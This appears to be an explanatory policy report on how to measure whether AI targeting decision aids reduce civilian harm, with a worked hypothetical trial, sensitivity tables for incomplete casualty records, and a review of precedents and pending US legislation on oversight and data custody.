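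The campaigns in Iraq and Syria (about 35,000 strikes) and Iran (13,500) were large enough for such a trial. Somalia had only 217 alleged strikes in the four years that Shabibi compared, so a trial there could have detected only a very large effect. Showing that an aid had halved a 10% rate, for example, would take about 430 strikes in each group.

### Reporting a result from incomplete records

Suppose each group in a trial has 2,000 strikes, and the combined records show civilian harm in 120 strikes without the aid and 78 with it, a fall of 35%. The true change depends on the share of harmful strikes that the records capture in each group. If nobody knows these shares, the custodian can publish the result for a range of plausible values.

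| | 40% recorded with the aid | 50% recorded with the aid | 60% recorded with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% recorded without the aid | 19% fall | 35% fall | 46% fall |
| 60% recorded without the aid | 2.5% fall | 22% fall | 35% fall |
| 70% recorded without the aid | 14% rise | 9% fall | 24% fall |

The same records are compatible with anything from a 46% fall to a 14% rise, before allowing for chance. A force that published only the 35% fall would be assuming that both recording rates are equal.

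The custodian should also publish the point at which the conclusion reverses:

```
reversal point = recording rate without the aid × (recorded harm with ÷ recorded harm without)
               = 60% × (78 ÷ 120)
               = 39%
```

If the records capture 60% of harmful strikes made without the aid, they must capture more than 39% of those made with it for the aid to look beneficial. A drop that large might be plausible if the casualty staff stayed the same size while the number of strikes doubled.

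A difference in recording rates can make the result statistically unclear long before the result reverses. If the rates are equal, the 95% range, which accounts only for chance, runs from a 14% fall to a 51% fall. If the recording rate is 60% without the aid and below about 52% with it, the range includes zero reduction.

Checking the strikes with no recorded harm makes these assumptions less important. Suppose investigators examine a random 400 of them in each group.

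| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded as harmful | 120 | 78 |
| No recorded harm | 1,880 | 1,922 |
| Harmful strikes found among the 400 checked | 17 | 15 |
| Estimated harmful strikes missed by the records | 80 | 72 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 150 |

The best estimate is now a 25% fall, instead of the 35% fall in the records. The recording rates are 60% and 52%. The 95% range runs from a 46% fall to a 5% rise, so the trial has not shown that the aid helps. If investigators checked 1,000 strikes in each group and found harm in the same proportions, the range would run from a 41% fall to a 4% fall. Both ranges would be wider if strikes by the same cell tended to have similar outcomes. The extra 1,200 investigations would be expensive, but without them the force would have only a promising estimate.

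### Proposals and precedents

The closest military precedent for continuous measurement comes from Afghanistan. The international force there recorded the date, time, place, unit, type of operation and civilian toll of each incident in a spreadsheet, and CNA checked and corrected the entries. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in January 2011 CNA noticed that rates of civilian harm were rising in several types of operation and alerted headquarters, which changed its operations, and the rates fell. This shows that a force can track harm during a war and use the results. But the force supplied the data and could have stopped supplying it, and the figures behind Lewis's drone comparison are classified.

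Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely log how they use decision aids and how well the aids work. An officer in each unit would report AI failures and user mistakes to a central repository, and the military would make at least some reports public. The reports would help other units avoid the same mistakes, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The officer would also be reporting on colleagues and commanders, so a unit with few reports might have made few mistakes or might have left some unreported.

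Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, proposes a procedural approach in which states set goals based on their own best past performance. States would also assess how a policy might affect civilians, explain their choices and invite comments, including from outside groups. The benchmarks would be mainly good practices, supplemented by numbers, so they wouldn't measure the effect of AI. But the process could improve a trial's design, because critics could object to a flattering baseline or a narrow definition of harm before the trial began.

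Hudson wants Congress to require a force to stop using the software in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, and to require an independent review and a public account. The main reasons for this are safety and accountability. Strikes carried out during the pause would make a poor comparison with those that used the software, because the month after an unusually bad one will probably look better whether or not the software caused the harm. The rule could also discourage a force from finding harm, so someone outside the force should decide when the evidence is credible.

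The British charity Every Casualty Counts publishes standards that ask casualty recorders to explain their definitions and methods, keep evidence for each entry, protect witnesses and correct mistakes. If every outside recorder in a trial followed them, the custodian could combine their lists more safely, but standards for recorders cannot make an armed force disclose its strikes.

International commitments on disclosure are also weak. By October 2025, 88 states had endorsed a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which commits them to collect and publish data on harm to civilians. The declaration is not a treaty, and its data commitment covers the effects of weapons but not the software that helped choose the target.

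### What the American bills would require

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not decision aids (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, and would require rules on traceability and audits. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviews the House and Senate versions of the bill and six separate Senate proposals.

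Both versions of the defence bill would create a Pentagon system for reporting AI failures. The House programme would also cover risks from the way people and AI work together, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). This is better than recording only technical faults, because the software at Minab may have worked as designed. But Wilbanks and Chappell found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires assessments of civilian harm from AI. The incident systems also have no denominator, so they could not be used to calculate a failure rate.

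Two of the Senate proposals include a comparison. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. The Senate's defence bill adopted the ban without the waiver, which is stricter but removes the test. The test didn't apply to decision aids anyway. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some supervised weapons if the secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and Congress didn't object, so the department that deploys the weapons would be judging its own claim about them.

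A separate House bill would, for five years, require commanders to check every AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the Pentagon logged every disagreement, it would learn how often the second source contradicted the software. At Minab, the old database would have qualified as the second source because it doesn't use AI, but checking against it would not have helped. The bill would be stronger if it required the second source to be independent and recent.

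Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require public test standards for AI in autonomous weapons, including how well people and machines perform together, and would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Responsible Statecraft reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior leaders to approve the use of AI in lethal targeting and notify Congress, though they could delay the notice on security grounds.

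| Proposal | Who would hold the data | Who could refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous casualty tracking, as in Afghanistan | The military command | The command |
| AI incident repository (Probasco and colleagues, both defence bills) | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, for reports it classifies |
| Impact statements and benchmarks (Margulies) | The department that sets the policy | The same department |
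| Pause and independent review (Hudson) | The force, until the reviewer obtains it | The force, unless a law guarantees access |
| Casualty-recording standards | Casualty recorders | Recorders, to protect witnesses |
| Data fields for each attack (Figueiredo and Lewis) | Each state's armed forces | Each state |
| Check against a non-AI source (Axios) | Commanders | The Pentagon |

The force or its government controls the data in every row except the one for casualty recorders. Congress can change this for American forces. It ordered the RAND study of casualty procedures by law, and a similar law could name a custodian, require the force to deposit its log every day and forbid it to withdraw the records later. Congress also required the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by law, so the Trump administration needed Congress's agreement to abolish it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.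 The Pentagon still cut most of its civilian harm staff, so the custodian would need its own budget as well.

Without such a law, Congress mostly has to rely on asking defence officials, who can decline to answer, as they did after Minab. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what members should ask about AI targeting and civilian protection. The House passed its defence bill in July 2026, and the two chambers usually agree on a final version in December or January.

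### Ethics, manipulation and unreachable sites

People in a war zone can't consent to a trial, and many would find it repugnant to decide randomly which software helps to choose targets near their homes. Randomization would determine only the order in which cells receive software that the force intends to install anyway, not whether to attack anyone, and the laws of war would apply to every strike. It would be wrong to withhold the aid for a trial if the force already had good evidence that it saved civilians, or to introduce it if there was good evidence that it was dangerous.

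Sensible ideas for protecting civilians can fail. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of those shots harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the change increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn people. A force that introduces AI software everywhere at once is still experimenting on civilians, but it learns much less than it would from a planned comparison.

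The trial still needs safeguards. The aid should first pass tests on old cases, including those Van Roo proposes, such as whether it flags outdated records and how often it misses protected sites compared with people under the same time pressure. It can then run alongside a working cell, with its advice recorded but hidden from the cell. During the trial, an independent board should review early results and be able to stop the trial if either group is doing clearly worse. Anyone who thinks AI should have no part in targeting will reject the trial even with these safeguards, because it would put the software into use.

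Officers who fill in the log after a strike could also manipulate it by leaving out warnings they dismissed or raising the number of civilians they claim to have expected. The software should therefore record each entry automatically at the time. It can also send the custodian a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false from the start or strikes that a secret unit never logged. The casualty recorders' evidence can help identify missing strikes, because a well-documented crater with no matching entry needs an explanation.

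The enemy can invent deaths or call dead fighters civilians. It usually won't know which cells have the aid, so its false reports should affect both groups about equally. This protection fails if the enemy learns the schedule, or if the cells with the aid carry out more of the strikes that are useful for propaganda. Investigators can check names against hospital, school and burial records, and the custodian can publish a second result that leaves out deaths with only one source.

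Investigators won't be able to reach many sites because of fighting, mines or a hostile government. They can study these sites through satellite images and telephone interviews, but they shouldn't replace them with sites that are easier to reach, where death rates may be different. They should report how many sites they missed in each group and how many deaths at those sites it would take to overturn the result.

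In the invented trial, suppose investigators could never reach the sites of one in ten strikes with no recorded harm. That is 188 strikes without the aid and 192 with it. The estimated benefit of 50 fewer harmful strikes would disappear if about 30% of the unreachable strikes with the aid had harmed civilians, compared with about 4% of those without it. Such a gap is unlikely if the two sets of places are similar, but much more plausible if the aid mainly found targets in besieged cities that nobody could enter.
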